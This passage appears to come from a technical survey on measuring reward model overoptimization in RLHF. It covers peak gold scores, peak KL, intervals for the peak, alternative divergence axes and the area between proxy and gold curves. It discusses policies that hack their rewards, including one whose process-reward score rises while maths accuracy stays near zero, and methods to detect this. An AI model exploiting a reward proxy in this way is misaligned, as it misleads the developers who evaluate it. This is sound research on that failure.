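When n is chosen on one half of the data and scored on the other, noise that favored an n in the first half does not carry over to the second. van Hasselt proved that this estimate is never too high on average. It is unbiased when all the points have the same true height, which is where the plain maximum does worst. Otherwise it is usually a little too low, because noise sometimes leads the experimenter to choose the wrong n. No estimator is unbiased in every case, and the downward bias from splitting can be larger than the upward bias it replaces. In an artificial classification problem that van Hasselt cites, the true error rate was 50%, while reporting the best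 result gave 41.7% and a nested form of the split gave 54.2%.

It seems best to report both numbers, since the true peak lies between them on average. The split estimate is also useful because it approximates what a developer would gain on new prompts after tuning n on a labeled sample.

Gui and colleagues tested a version of this on public data with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. They used half of the data to check whether the responses with the highest proxy scores were worse than average. If so, they capped n at the best value in that half. They then measured the result on the other half. The cap raised the share of correct answers by 0.9 percentage points on average compared with always using best-of-32. The gain was 9.2 points in the six combinations of task and reward model where the top-ranked responses were worse than average, all of which involved writing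 code. In most of the other combinations, using all 32 responses would have lost little accuracy.

### How the peak grows with data and reward model size

Gao and colleagues found that, above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models and more data both gave higher maximum gold scores. Larger reward models didn't start improving with noticeably less data, but they generally improved faster after the threshold. Gao and colleagues caution that some of their other internal findings contradict a threshold shared across model sizes, so it may be an artifact of this setup.

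"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests whether the small datasets failed only because they allowed too few training steps. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Aouad and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gain in gold reward that depends on the amount of data. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The gain is then at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

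The minimum appears because two separate limits apply:

- **The KL budget:** a policy that moves K nats from the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K), however much its developers know about the gold reward.
- **The data:** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

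Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when the budgets are large. The gain therefore grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Returns to data diminish quickly. With p = 1 and an ample KL budget, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%.

Their advice that the KL budget K should grow like log(pM) follows from the same formula. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The formula can't give a budget for a particular reward model, because p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured. But the effect of adding data doesn't depend on p. Taken at face value, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 (log 10) more nats. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, n should then grow in proportion to M.

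The theory limits the height of the peak but doesn't explain the fall after it. In the derivation, the ideal proxy's expected reward equals the expected gold reward, so further optimization never lowers the expected gold reward. The decline must come from errors in real trained proxies, which the theory leaves out.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they averaged the gold gain over 128 test prompts at each value of n and took the highest average as the peak. They fitted straight lines to the ten peaks of the 0.6B proxies against four functions of M. The R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

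This is strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but the 0.6B results barely distinguish √log M from log M. The adjusted p-value for the difference is 1.000, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. One reason is that the two functions are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. For ten values of M spaced as in the experiment, a linear fit of one to the other has an R² of 0.998. The 1.7B and 4B proxies do favor √log M, with adjusted p-values below 0.05 when the labels are noise-free.

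The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards also suggests that the newer proxies have no threshold at 2,000 like the one Gao and colleagues saw. The difference may be because the newer proxies start from better language models.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and exponential tilting instead of training a policy. Exponential tilting reweights the responses in a fixed pool to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

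They also measure each peak on the same 128 prompts that they used to choose n, so the peaks are biased upwards. The shared pool should keep this bias small, and if the bias is similar for every proxy, it only shifts the fitted line up.

The cap on n may matter more. The largest n is 8,192, which is about 8 nats, but with p = 1 the paper's own advice is to go beyond 8 nats once M exceeds about 3,000. If the proxies with the most data were still improving at n = 8,192, their true peaks are higher than the ones in the fit.

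Finally, the number of prompts grows with M, because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so the law may describe the value of more varied prompts as much as the value of more labels.

A larger policy gains less from optimization against the same reward model, so a table of peak gold scores ranks reward models fairly only if developers optimize the same policy against each one.

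### Equal peaks, different curves

Two reward models can have the same peak gold score and still call for different decisions. Suppose C and D both follow the best-of-n formula and peak at a gain of 1.0, C at 4 nats and D at 9 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with C | Gain with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The curves cross at about 5.8 nats. C is better for a developer whose budget is below that, and D is better for one whose budget is above it. D is also much safer for anyone who might overshoot.

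The peak gold score does not include the loss after the peak, which varies widely in real data too. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 math problems and had the same reward model, Tulu-3 8B, score them in different formats. When it scored each answer together with its question, the share of correct answers peaked at n = 64 and was 0.5 percentage points lower at n = 256, a difference within the noise. When it scored the answers without the question, the share peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points.

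The peak gold score also can't distinguish between harmful reward models. The base policy is the first point on every curve, with a gain of zero, so the peak can't be negative. On a code-generation benchmark, Gui and colleagues found three reward models for which any n above 1 did harm. All three have a peak gold score of zero, although the share of correct programs dropped by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

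Zhang and colleagues explain why a reward model can look fine at first and fail later. In their model, gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a faulty proxy swaps scores among some responses. The policy then weights responses exponentially by proxy score. The KL divergence depends only on the strength of this weighting, not on the proxy's errors, so every proxy can be compared at the same KL. The following table uses their formula to show win rates against the base policy, starting at 0.50, for a proxy that reverses the order of the best fifth of responses and one that reverses the order of the worst fifth.

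| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Best fifth reversed | Worst fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Reward model errors on the best responses do almost no harm at small KL but a lot of harm at large KL. Errors on the worst responses hardly matter at any KL, because optimization soon moves the policy away from them.

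The peak gold score therefore depends mostly on how well the proxy ranks the best responses. If the proxy reverses the order of the best fifth, the win rate peaks at 0.85, whereas with the correct proxy it approaches 1. But a developer who stops at 0.65 nats would lose only two percentage points of win rate by using the worse proxy.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained an 8B model with reinforcement learning to answer medical and financial questions. Instead of a trained reward model, they used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that another language model checks. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also acted as the gold judge. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined by comparing a single pair of answers, win rates peaked early, then fell rapidly. With rubrics refined repeatedly on varied, high-quality answers, win rates stayed high for much longer and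 fell only late in training. That longer plateau would help a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training, but the peak gold score doesn't reflect it because it uses only the best checkpoint of each run.

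## What does the KL divergence at the peak measure?

Peak KL is the KL divergence at which gold reward is highest. It estimates how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before further optimization lowers true quality. It comes from one reward model's measured curve, whereas Aouad and colleagues derive their budget from the amount of data.

Peak KL is attractive as a stopping rule because developers can measure a policy's KL divergence without gold labels. They could find the peak once, in an experiment with a gold reward model, and stop later training runs at the same KL. Apart from the matching peaks of the 1.2B and 6B policies, the main support for this use comes from experiments in which Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. In those experiments, gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A larger penalty made gold reward level off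 sooner, which had the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cruder rule that doesn't use the peak. Developers abandon a trial run if its KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion at each of several steps in a row. This catches unstable runs but can miss a stable run that goes past the peak.

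For best-of-n, the peak is the point where winners with a higher proxy percentile stop tending to have a higher gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues differentiate the density of the winner's proxy percentile u with respect to n and get the factor 1/n + log u, which averages zero over winners. The slope of the gold curve at n is therefore the covariance, among winners, between gold reward and log u. This covariance is positive before the peak, zero at the peak and negative beyond it. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold, and finding it takes a calibration sample with true rewards.

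### Why the peak is hard to locate

The peak of an overoptimization curve is hard to locate because the curve is flat near it. A best-of-n curve that follows the standard formula lies below its peak by exactly β(d − d*)², so a small step away from d* barely lowers the gold reward. In the earlier example that peaks at 6.25 nats (α = 1, β = 0.2), the peak is at an n of about 1,400, but every n from about 320 to 7,600 gives a gold reward within 0.02 of the maximum.

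An experimenter who picked n = 320 as the best point would report a peak height of 1.23 instead of 1.25, an error of less than 2%, but would put the peak KL at 4.8 nats, which is 24% too low. Reinforcement learning curves are also flat near the peak. In the earlier example that peaks at 7.4 nats, gold reward stays within 0.02 of its maximum from 5.1 to 10.2 nats.

Four times as many prompts halve the standard error of each point, but they shrink the range of points that look as good as the peak by only 29%, because the width of that range, measured in d, is proportional to the square root of the tolerance.

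The flatness near the peak helps a developer who only wants a reasonable stopping point, because stopping somewhat early or late loses little true reward. In a toy example from *Critical-State RL* (2026), the true reward peaks at 0.565, at a KL divergence of 0.040 nats. A rule based on a noisy measurement of the true reward stops at 0.036 nats on average and gets 0.560. A rule based only on the proxy stops at 0.064 nats, about 60% too far, and still gets 0.547. Running to the end, at 0.135 nats, gives 0.449. These numbers depend on a penalty that the example assumes, but any smooth peak behaves similarly.

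A more useful measure may therefore be the range of KL over which gold reward stays within a stated distance of its maximum. That range is easier to estimate than a single point, and developers can use it to judge how much gold reward they would lose by misjudging the KL budget.

### Intervals for the peak's location

Under the best-of-n formula, the fitted peak distance d* = α/2β is a ratio of two noisy estimates. Economists face the same problem with the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution first rises with national income and then falls. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, compare two ways to put an interval around such a turning point:

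- **The delta method** treats the ratio as a straight-line function of α and β near their estimates. The variance of d* is then approximately [Var(α) − 4d*·Cov(α, β) + 4d*²·Var(β)]/4β². The interval is always symmetric around the estimate.
- **Fieller's method** tests every candidate distance. The slope of the fitted curve at a distance d is α − 2βd, and the interval contains every d at which this slope is not significantly different from zero. It is usually longer on one side.

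In their example, the fitted turning point is at an income of $12,800 per person. The 95% delta interval runs from $9,400 to $16,200, and the Fieller interval from $10,000 to $26,700. The highest income in the data is about $18,100, which is inside the Fieller interval, so the data may contain no downturn.

The same thing can happen with a reward model. Suppose an experimenter measures gold reward at every 0.2 in d, with an independent standard error of 0.1 at each point, and the fit gives α = 1 and β = 0.2. The table shows the 95% intervals when the data stop just before the peak and when they extend well beyond it. These two data ranges are roughly the ones Gao and colleagues had before and after they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000.

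| Data extend to | Peak KL, delta method | Peak KL, Fieller's method | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 nats (n ≈ 860) | 3.5 to 9.8 | 4.2 to 12.6 | 1.09 to 1.41 |
| 10.2 nats (n ≈ 76,000) | 5.0 to 7.6 | 5.2 to 8.0 | 1.19 to 1.31 |

With the shorter data, the peak's height is known to within 13%, but the Fieller interval for its location runs from about n = 180 to n = 790,000.

If β is not significantly different from zero, the Fieller interval has no upper limit. As long as α is clearly positive, it still has a lower limit, so the experimenter learns that any peak lies beyond a certain distance but not how far beyond. The missing upper limit is correct, because a straight line, which has no peak, would fit the data. The delta method gives a finite interval even then. In a simulation study, Lye and Hirschberg (2004) found that Fieller intervals can contain the true turning point far more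 reliably than delta intervals unless the squared term is estimated very precisely. Plassmann and Khanna (2007) also warn that the delta method can mislead, and recommend computing the estimator's exact distribution or approximating it by simulation.

Another option is the bootstrap. The experimenter resamples the original prompts with replacement, recomputes the whole curve, finds its peak, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the peaks form the interval. This suits best-of-n well, because resampling whole prompts preserves the noise that neighboring points share, which is missing from the table because its errors are independent. Wood (2009), in *Bootstrapping confidence levels for hypotheses about regression models*, also uses the resampled curves to attach a confidence level to the claim that a curve turns down at all. He advises writing the model so that its coefficients are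 the quantities of interest, such as the location and value of the optimum. For best-of-n, this means fitting R = H·x(2 − x), where x = d/d* and H is the peak height, and reading off H and d*.

All these intervals allow for noise but assume that the formula is correct. If the experimenter fits the reinforcement learning formula to the same best-of-n curve, using the points up to 5.8 nats, the two curves differ by at most 0.06 at those points. That is less than the standard error, yet the reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at 37 nats. Similarly, the logarithmic formula and a quadratic in d fit Rafailov and colleagues' win rates about equally well. An interval from one formula is trustworthy only if the data include a clear decline.

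### Peaks beyond the end of the data

If a curve is still rising at the last point measured, its peak KL and peak height are only lower bounds, and an experimenter should report the KL as, for example, "above 8 nats". The same is true if the curve dips slightly at the end and the dip could be noise.

Averages over reward models or training runs come out too low when researchers drop unreached peaks or replace them with the largest KL divergence measured. Suppose the data stop at 8 nats, three reward models peak at 5, 6 and 7 nats, and two are still rising. Dropping those two gives a mean of 6.0, and entering 8 for each gives 6.8. If their true peaks are at 10 and 14, the true mean is 8.4. The error is largest for groups that contain the most robust reward models, so a comparison with a baseline will understate the benefit of a new method. The median avoids this problem if fewer than half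 of the peaks are unreached and those all lie above the measured ones. In this example it is 7 whatever the two missing values are.

Replacing unreached peaks with fitted ones is worse. Lye and Hirschberg point out that the ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no finite mean or variance, so an average of fitted peaks need not converge as the number of runs grows. A single run can dominate the average. If noise lowers the estimate of β to 0.01 while α stays at 1, the fitted peak is at 2,500 nats.

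Extending a best-of-n curve to its peak takes a lot of computation, because each additional nat of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many responses. Going from 8 to 12 nats requires about 55 times as many. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter can train for longer, although a run may become unstable before it reaches the peak.

### What KL divergence leaves out

Even when the peak is located exactly, its KL divergence is an average over prompts, and the gain can peak at very different KL values on different prompts. Suppose half the prompts follow the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and the other half with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The average curve has β = 0.2 and peaks at 6.25 nats. At that point, the first half of the prompts have already lost a quarter of their gain, because they peaked at 2.8 nats, while the others would keep improving until 25 nats. In reinforcement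 learning, the KL divergence itself also varies between prompts. A policy that has moved 2 nats on half of its prompts and 18 on the rest has the same average as one that has moved 10 on all of them.

The KL divergence after reinforcement learning is also only an estimate from sampled responses. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are normally distributed, their variance is twice the KL divergence, so at 10 nats, 128 responses give a standard error of about 0.4 nats. This error is minor compared with the error from the flatness of the peak, but it matters in small samples. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another training algorithm using smoothed curves of reward against KL divergence, and attributes the differences between the two curves mostly to noise.

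A more basic objection is that KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects reward. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting either proxy or gold reward, and that a small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially while increasing the KL divergence only slightly. For example, if a policy learned to open every answer with a stock phrase that the base policy uses once in a thousand answers, this would add 6.9 nats, more than the whole budget in the best-of-n example, even if the rest of the answer stayed the same.

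*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from the base policy. KL divergence grew roughly linearly without immediate collapse for policies with 1B and 6.9B parameters, but similar values coincided with severe overoptimization for a 2.8B policy. A fixed KL budget would have been too loose for the 2.8B policy or needlessly tight for the other two.

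### Other ways to measure the amount of optimization

Several researchers have tried replacing KL divergence with another measure of optimization.

Optimization can also be measured by proxy reward, which the optimizer directly tries to increase, so that changes that don't affect it are ignored. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which use KL very differently, look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, but reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then peaks at a higher gold reward. However, the position of the peak depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, so researchers must calibrate two reward models in the same way before comparing them.

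Proxy reward is also a worse axis than KL divergence for comparing runs with different KL penalties. At a given KL divergence, a penalty increased the proxy reward but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. Runs with different penalties therefore share one gold reward curve when plotted against KL divergence, but have separate curves when plotted against proxy reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes the chi-squared (χ²) divergence as a training penalty, but it could also serve as a plot axis. To compute it, divide each response's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the base policy, average this ratio over the optimized policy's responses, and subtract 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that has become a million times more likely counts as about 14 in the KL average but as a million in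 the χ² average.

The advantage of χ² is that it gives a lower bound on the gain in gold reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the base policy's responses, and let P be the gain in proxy reward. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, the gain in gold reward is at least (P − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r. For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With r = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores, the guaranteed gain is largest near n = 10, at 0.71 standard deviations, and falls to zero before n = 60. Finding this safe stopping point requires only an estimate of r. The bound is very cautious because it has to hold for every gold reward with that correlation.

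The experimental evidence for χ² in language models is modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard, with five seeds per setting. Median gold reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds with the KL penalty (0.27). The standard deviation with the χ² penalty was only 0.07, so the more noticeable benefit may be consistency across seeds. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

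χ² is impractical as a plotting axis. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a χ² of about 490 million. Almost all of that total comes from responses too rare to appear in a sample, so the estimate would be useless at the distances that reinforcement learning reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues also question which distributions the divergence should compare. For a chatbot that answers once, comparing the two policies' distributions of responses is enough. For a system that acts over many steps, small differences in its actions at each step can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing divergence between the situations the two policies reached improved on the base policy, but penalizing divergence between their actions did not.

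In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy directly on preference pairs and track its reward margin, which is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They use the average margin in place of d in the reinforcement learning formula, and GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. With six training settings for each of two models, win rates rose and then fell, and they report that the formula fit well.

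The margin takes little compute because it doesn't require the base policy. But it measures how strongly the policy separates the training pairs, not how far the policy has moved from the base policy. An untrained policy can have a margin above or below zero, so zero on the axis doesn't correspond to the base policy, and the logarithm in the formula is undefined for negative values. A peak margin is useful for tuning this training method, but researchers can't convert it to nats.

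The forward KL averages over the base policy's responses instead of the optimized policy's. Rafailov and colleagues approximated it by the drop in log-probability of the preferred responses in held-out data, since the base policy had been trained to imitate such responses. Win rates again rose and then fell. The approximation avoids sampling from the policy, but it can miss new behavior because it uses only responses that people had already preferred.

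Developers can also stop training without fixing a KL distance in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports stopping a 7B model's training when a statistic for detecting reward hacking indicated it. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty. The experiment didn't include a run stopped at its measured peak KL, which would be the more direct comparison.

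## What does the area between the proxy and gold curves measure?

The area between the proxy and gold curves measures how much the proxy reward overstates the gold reward over a range of optimization. Peak scores can't measure this because they describe only the gold curve. But the area also depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, the cut-off the experimenter chooses for the calculation, and the quantity on the horizontal axis. Changing any of these can reverse a ranking of reward models.

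### The gap at one point

The gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward at one amount of optimization, with both on the common scale described earlier. If the proxy has risen by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.4, the gap is 0.6. (Some scores instead compare the policy's gold reward with that of a policy optimized on the gold reward itself, which is a different quantity.)

Gao and colleagues describe the gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and take it as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. Because a KL penalty widened the gap without measurably increasing gold reward, they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. The gold curves alone would have given them no reason to prefer either setting.

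Later work also uses the gap at single points. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the difference between a biased reward and a clean one at each training step to find when a policy starts exploiting the bias. It looks for the first step at which both the smoothed gap and the share of high-scoring outputs that use the shortcut pass their thresholds, and repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds.

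*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) defines a "hacking gap" as the reward model's average error on the responses the policy selects. If the errors are normally distributed under the base policy, this gap grows without limit as n increases in ordinary best-of-n. It levels off in the paper's privacy-protecting variant. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses the ratio of expected gold reward to expected proxy reward.

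### From the gap to the area

The gap area adds up the gaps from the base policy to a cut-off. Let P and G be the proxy and gold gains at position x on the horizontal axis, and let D be the cut-off. Then

gap area = ∫₀ᴰ (P − G) dx

With a limited number of measured points, the experimenter can estimate the area by joining neighboring gaps with straight lines and adding up the areas of the strips below them. Dividing the total by D gives the average gap, which is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the rewards. An average gap of 0.45 means that the proxy overstates the gain by an average of 0.45 standard deviations of gold reward over the range.

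The area has two statistical advantages over the peak scores. It sums the measured gaps with fixed weights, so noise is about as likely to raise the area as to lower it, whereas noise biases the measured peak upwards. The area can also be computed for any curve that reaches the cut-off, even one that is still rising there and has not yet peaked.

Despite these advantages, a search of preprints found no paper that reports the gap area as its main score. Aouad and colleagues, for example, estimated proxy and gold gains for every proxy across their whole range of n, which is enough to compute the areas, but they based their scaling law on the gold peaks.

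### A large area without any decline

The gap area can be large even if gold reward never falls. The noisy proxy from earlier equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance. Under best-of-n, its gold gain is about 0.9d and its raw proxy gain is about 1.8d, so the area up to d = 3 (9 nats) is about 4. A second reward model might have a proxy gain of exactly d and a gold gain that follows the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2. Its gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats and then declines, yet its area is only 1.8. Ranking by area would favor the second reward model, although its gold gain at 9 nats is 1.2, compared with about 2.8 for the noisy proxy.

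In real training, the gap can be large even when the true measure barely moves. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not only the final answer. With a 1.5B reward model from the Skywork family, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while final-answer accuracy stayed near zero and never exceeded 3–4%. With a 7B reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero.

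The Skywork score estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, so it is on the same scale as accuracy. The gap between the two at the end of training was more than 0.7. The peak scores would show a gain of at most a few percentage points, which would indicate that training had failed but not that the reward model was predicting a high success rate.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the reward gain came from style. On unseen problems from the 2025 examination, the average reward was 0.246 for the base policy and 0.641 after training, a gain of 0.395. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, which removed 0.169, or 43%, of the gain. They attribute the remaining 0.226 to content, but that need not mean better reasoning, since accuracy on the 2024 problems had barely moved. The rephrasing test can detect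 part of the gap without needing correct answers, but it probably gives only a lower limit on how much the reward overstates improvement.

The area can also be zero even though gold reward has declined. Suppose the proxy gain is 0.5d and the gold gain is d(1 − 0.25d). The gold reward peaks at d = 2 and has lost a quarter of its peak gain by d = 3. The proxy understates the gold gain before the peak and overstates it afterward, and the two parts cancel exactly over the range from 0 to 3. Adding up the absolute size of each gap would prevent this cancellation, but noise would then always increase the total, even for a perfectly calibrated proxy.

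### The scale of the proxy

In a new hypothetical example, reward model A has a proxy gain of d and a gold gain of 0.70d. The gap is 0.30d, and the area between the curves up to d = 3 is 1.35. Doubling every proxy score leaves the gold curve unchanged but widens the gap to 1.30d and increases the area to 5.85, more than four times as large.

Adding a constant has a similar effect if the experimenter doesn't recenter the scores. A proxy equal to the gold reward plus 2 gives the policy nothing to exploit, but the gap is 2 at every point and the area up to d = 3 is 6. Wahi therefore suggests reporting the gap after subtracting the base policy's gap, which separates errors present before optimization from errors that optimization adds. Wahi also advises reporting proxy and gold reward separately, since no version of the gap replaces them.

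Recentering removes the constant, and recalibrating against the gold model's soft labels removes the arbitrary scale. Doubling a proxy's scores halves the best-fitting scale factor, so the area after recalibration stays the same. But the soft labels and the plotted gold curve have to use the same units. If the soft labels come from raw gold scores and the experimenter then divides the gold curve by its standard deviation, they also have to divide the proxy curve by that number.

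A single factor can't correct every error in the proxy, however. The experimenter fits it to ordinary pairs of responses, and it scales the whole curve equally. If the proxy is accurate near the base policy but scores responses far too high at 9 nats, its scores there will still be too high after recalibration. This is useful if the area is meant to measure exploitation, because the error that optimization uncovers remains visible.

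Recalibration also matches probabilities, which is not quite the same as matching rewards. In the noisy example, multiplying the proxy by 0.5 would make its gain equal the gold gain at every point. But if the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the soft labels come directly from them, the best-fitting factor is about 0.42. This is because pairs with the same lead in proxy score have different true leads, and averaging the corresponding probabilities pulls them towards 50%. The recalibrated proxy therefore slightly understates the gold gain, and the area goes from about 4 to about −0.7, although the selected responses are the same.

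Small errors in the factor matter because the gap is the difference between two larger numbers. The area under model A's proxy curve up to d = 3 is 4.5, so a factor that is 10% too high adds 0.45 to the gap area, which is a third of its true value.

A more serious problem is that recalibration gives useless reward models excellent scores. If a proxy ranks responses no better than chance, the best-fitting factor is close to zero, because any confident prediction would make the fit worse. The recalibrated proxy curve is nearly flat, and so is the gold curve, since selecting by chance brings no gain, so the area between them is almost zero. The near-chance reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons would probably score well.

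Aouad and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. The expected reward of their ideal proxy equals the expected gold reward, so the expected gap area is zero at any cut-off, for any optimizer that uses only the comparison data. This holds with 600 comparisons or 300,000, although the achievable gain differs. A small area therefore indicates that the proxy predicts the gold reward accurately, but the experimenter also needs the peak gold score to judge whether the predicted gain is worthwhile.

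### The cut-off and the axis

Suppose a second reward model, B, also has a proxy gain of d, but a gap of 0.14d². B's gap is smaller than A's until d = 2.14, where the KL divergence is about 4.6 nats, and larger after that. The following table gives the gap areas for three cut-offs, first with d on the horizontal axis and then with the KL divergence. A smaller area is better.

| Cut-off | A, against d | B, against d | A, against KL | B, against KL |
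|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nats (d = 2) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 9 nats (d = 3) | 1.35 | 1.26 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| 16 nats (d = 4) | 2.40 | 2.99 | 12.80 | 17.92 |

B is better at 4 nats and A is better at 16 on either axis. At 9 nats, the same measurements give B the smaller area against d and A the smaller area against KL, so the ranking depends on the axis. Since KL is the square of d, a short step in d at distance d is 2d times as long in KL. Plotting against KL therefore gives more weight to the far end of the curve, where B's gap is wider.

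Dividing the area by the length of the axis gives the average gap, but whether A or B has the larger gap still depends on the axis. At 9 nats, the average gap is 0.45 for A and 0.42 for B when plotted against d, and 0.60 for A and 0.63 for B when plotted against KL.

The choice of axis is an assumption about where optimization will stop. The average gap over d is the expected overstatement if a developer is equally likely to stop at any d up to the cut-off, and the average over KL is the expected overstatement if they are equally likely to stop at any KL. A developer who knows the stopping point needs only the gap there. Others can compare two reward models by plotting both gap curves. If one curve stays below the other over the whole range, that reward model has the smaller area at every cut-off and on every axis. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the cut-off and axis, and the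 experimenter should say so.

In reinforcement learning, training steps are a less reliable axis than d. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the area against steps would rank reward models much as the area against d does. With a large penalty, the KL divergence levels off while training continues, so the area against steps keeps growing although the policy has stopped moving away from the base policy. Distance can also differ between policies trained for the same number of steps, as when their 6B policy had a lower KL divergence than their 1.2B policy.

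The cut-off also matters in experiments that reach much higher KL. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410M policy in four rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model each time. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold scores fell below zero, while the fourth-round scores stayed positive at high KL. An area that stopped at 150 nats would miss this drop. In some of their runs, each round continued from the previous round's policy, which was already far from the original. Those curves lack the part near zero KL, so an area starting from zero can't be computed for them.

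### Why the fitted formulas don't give a reliable area

If the proxy and gold curves both followed the best-of-n formula, with coefficients α_P and β_P for the proxy and α_G and β_G for the gold, the area against d up to D would be

(α_P − α_G)D²/2 + (β_G − β_P)D³/3

The corresponding expression for reinforcement learning is

(D²/2)·[(α_P − α_G) + (β_G − β_P)(log D − ½)]

An experimenter could then calculate the area for any cut-off from four published coefficients. But only the gold part of these expressions is well supported, because Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy curve.

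Even a modest misfit can make a comparison unreliable. Suppose the true proxy gain is d, as for models A and B, but the fit gives d − 0.03d². At d = 3 the fitted value is 2.73 instead of 3, a 9% error. Over the whole range, the error reduces the area by 0.27, which is a fifth of A's total and three times the difference between A and B. The errors for two reward models would cancel only if their proxy curves bent in the same way, and Gao and colleagues saw occasional outliers among very small reward models and datasets.

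It is better to calculate the area from the measured gaps, joined by straight lines. The points need to be reasonably close together, because straight lines overstate the area under a gap curve that bends upwards. With measurements only at d = 0, 1, 2 and 3, model B's area comes out as 1.33, nearly the same as A's, instead of 1.26. Proxy scores need no gold labels, so the experimenter can easily measure the proxy curve at many points and use a fitted formula only for the gold curve, within the range of the data.

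### Errors that cancel between responses

Each point on the two curves is an average over responses, so the gap between them can be zero even if the proxy scores every response wrong. If it scores half of them one point too high and the other half one point too low, the averages are equal. Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing averages misses differences among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on further optimization.

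One method compares the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. It first standardizes both to mean zero and variance one, so that doubling or shifting a reward model's scores makes no difference. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more similar scores are, on average, within each set than between the two sets. The result is close to zero if the sets have the same distribution.

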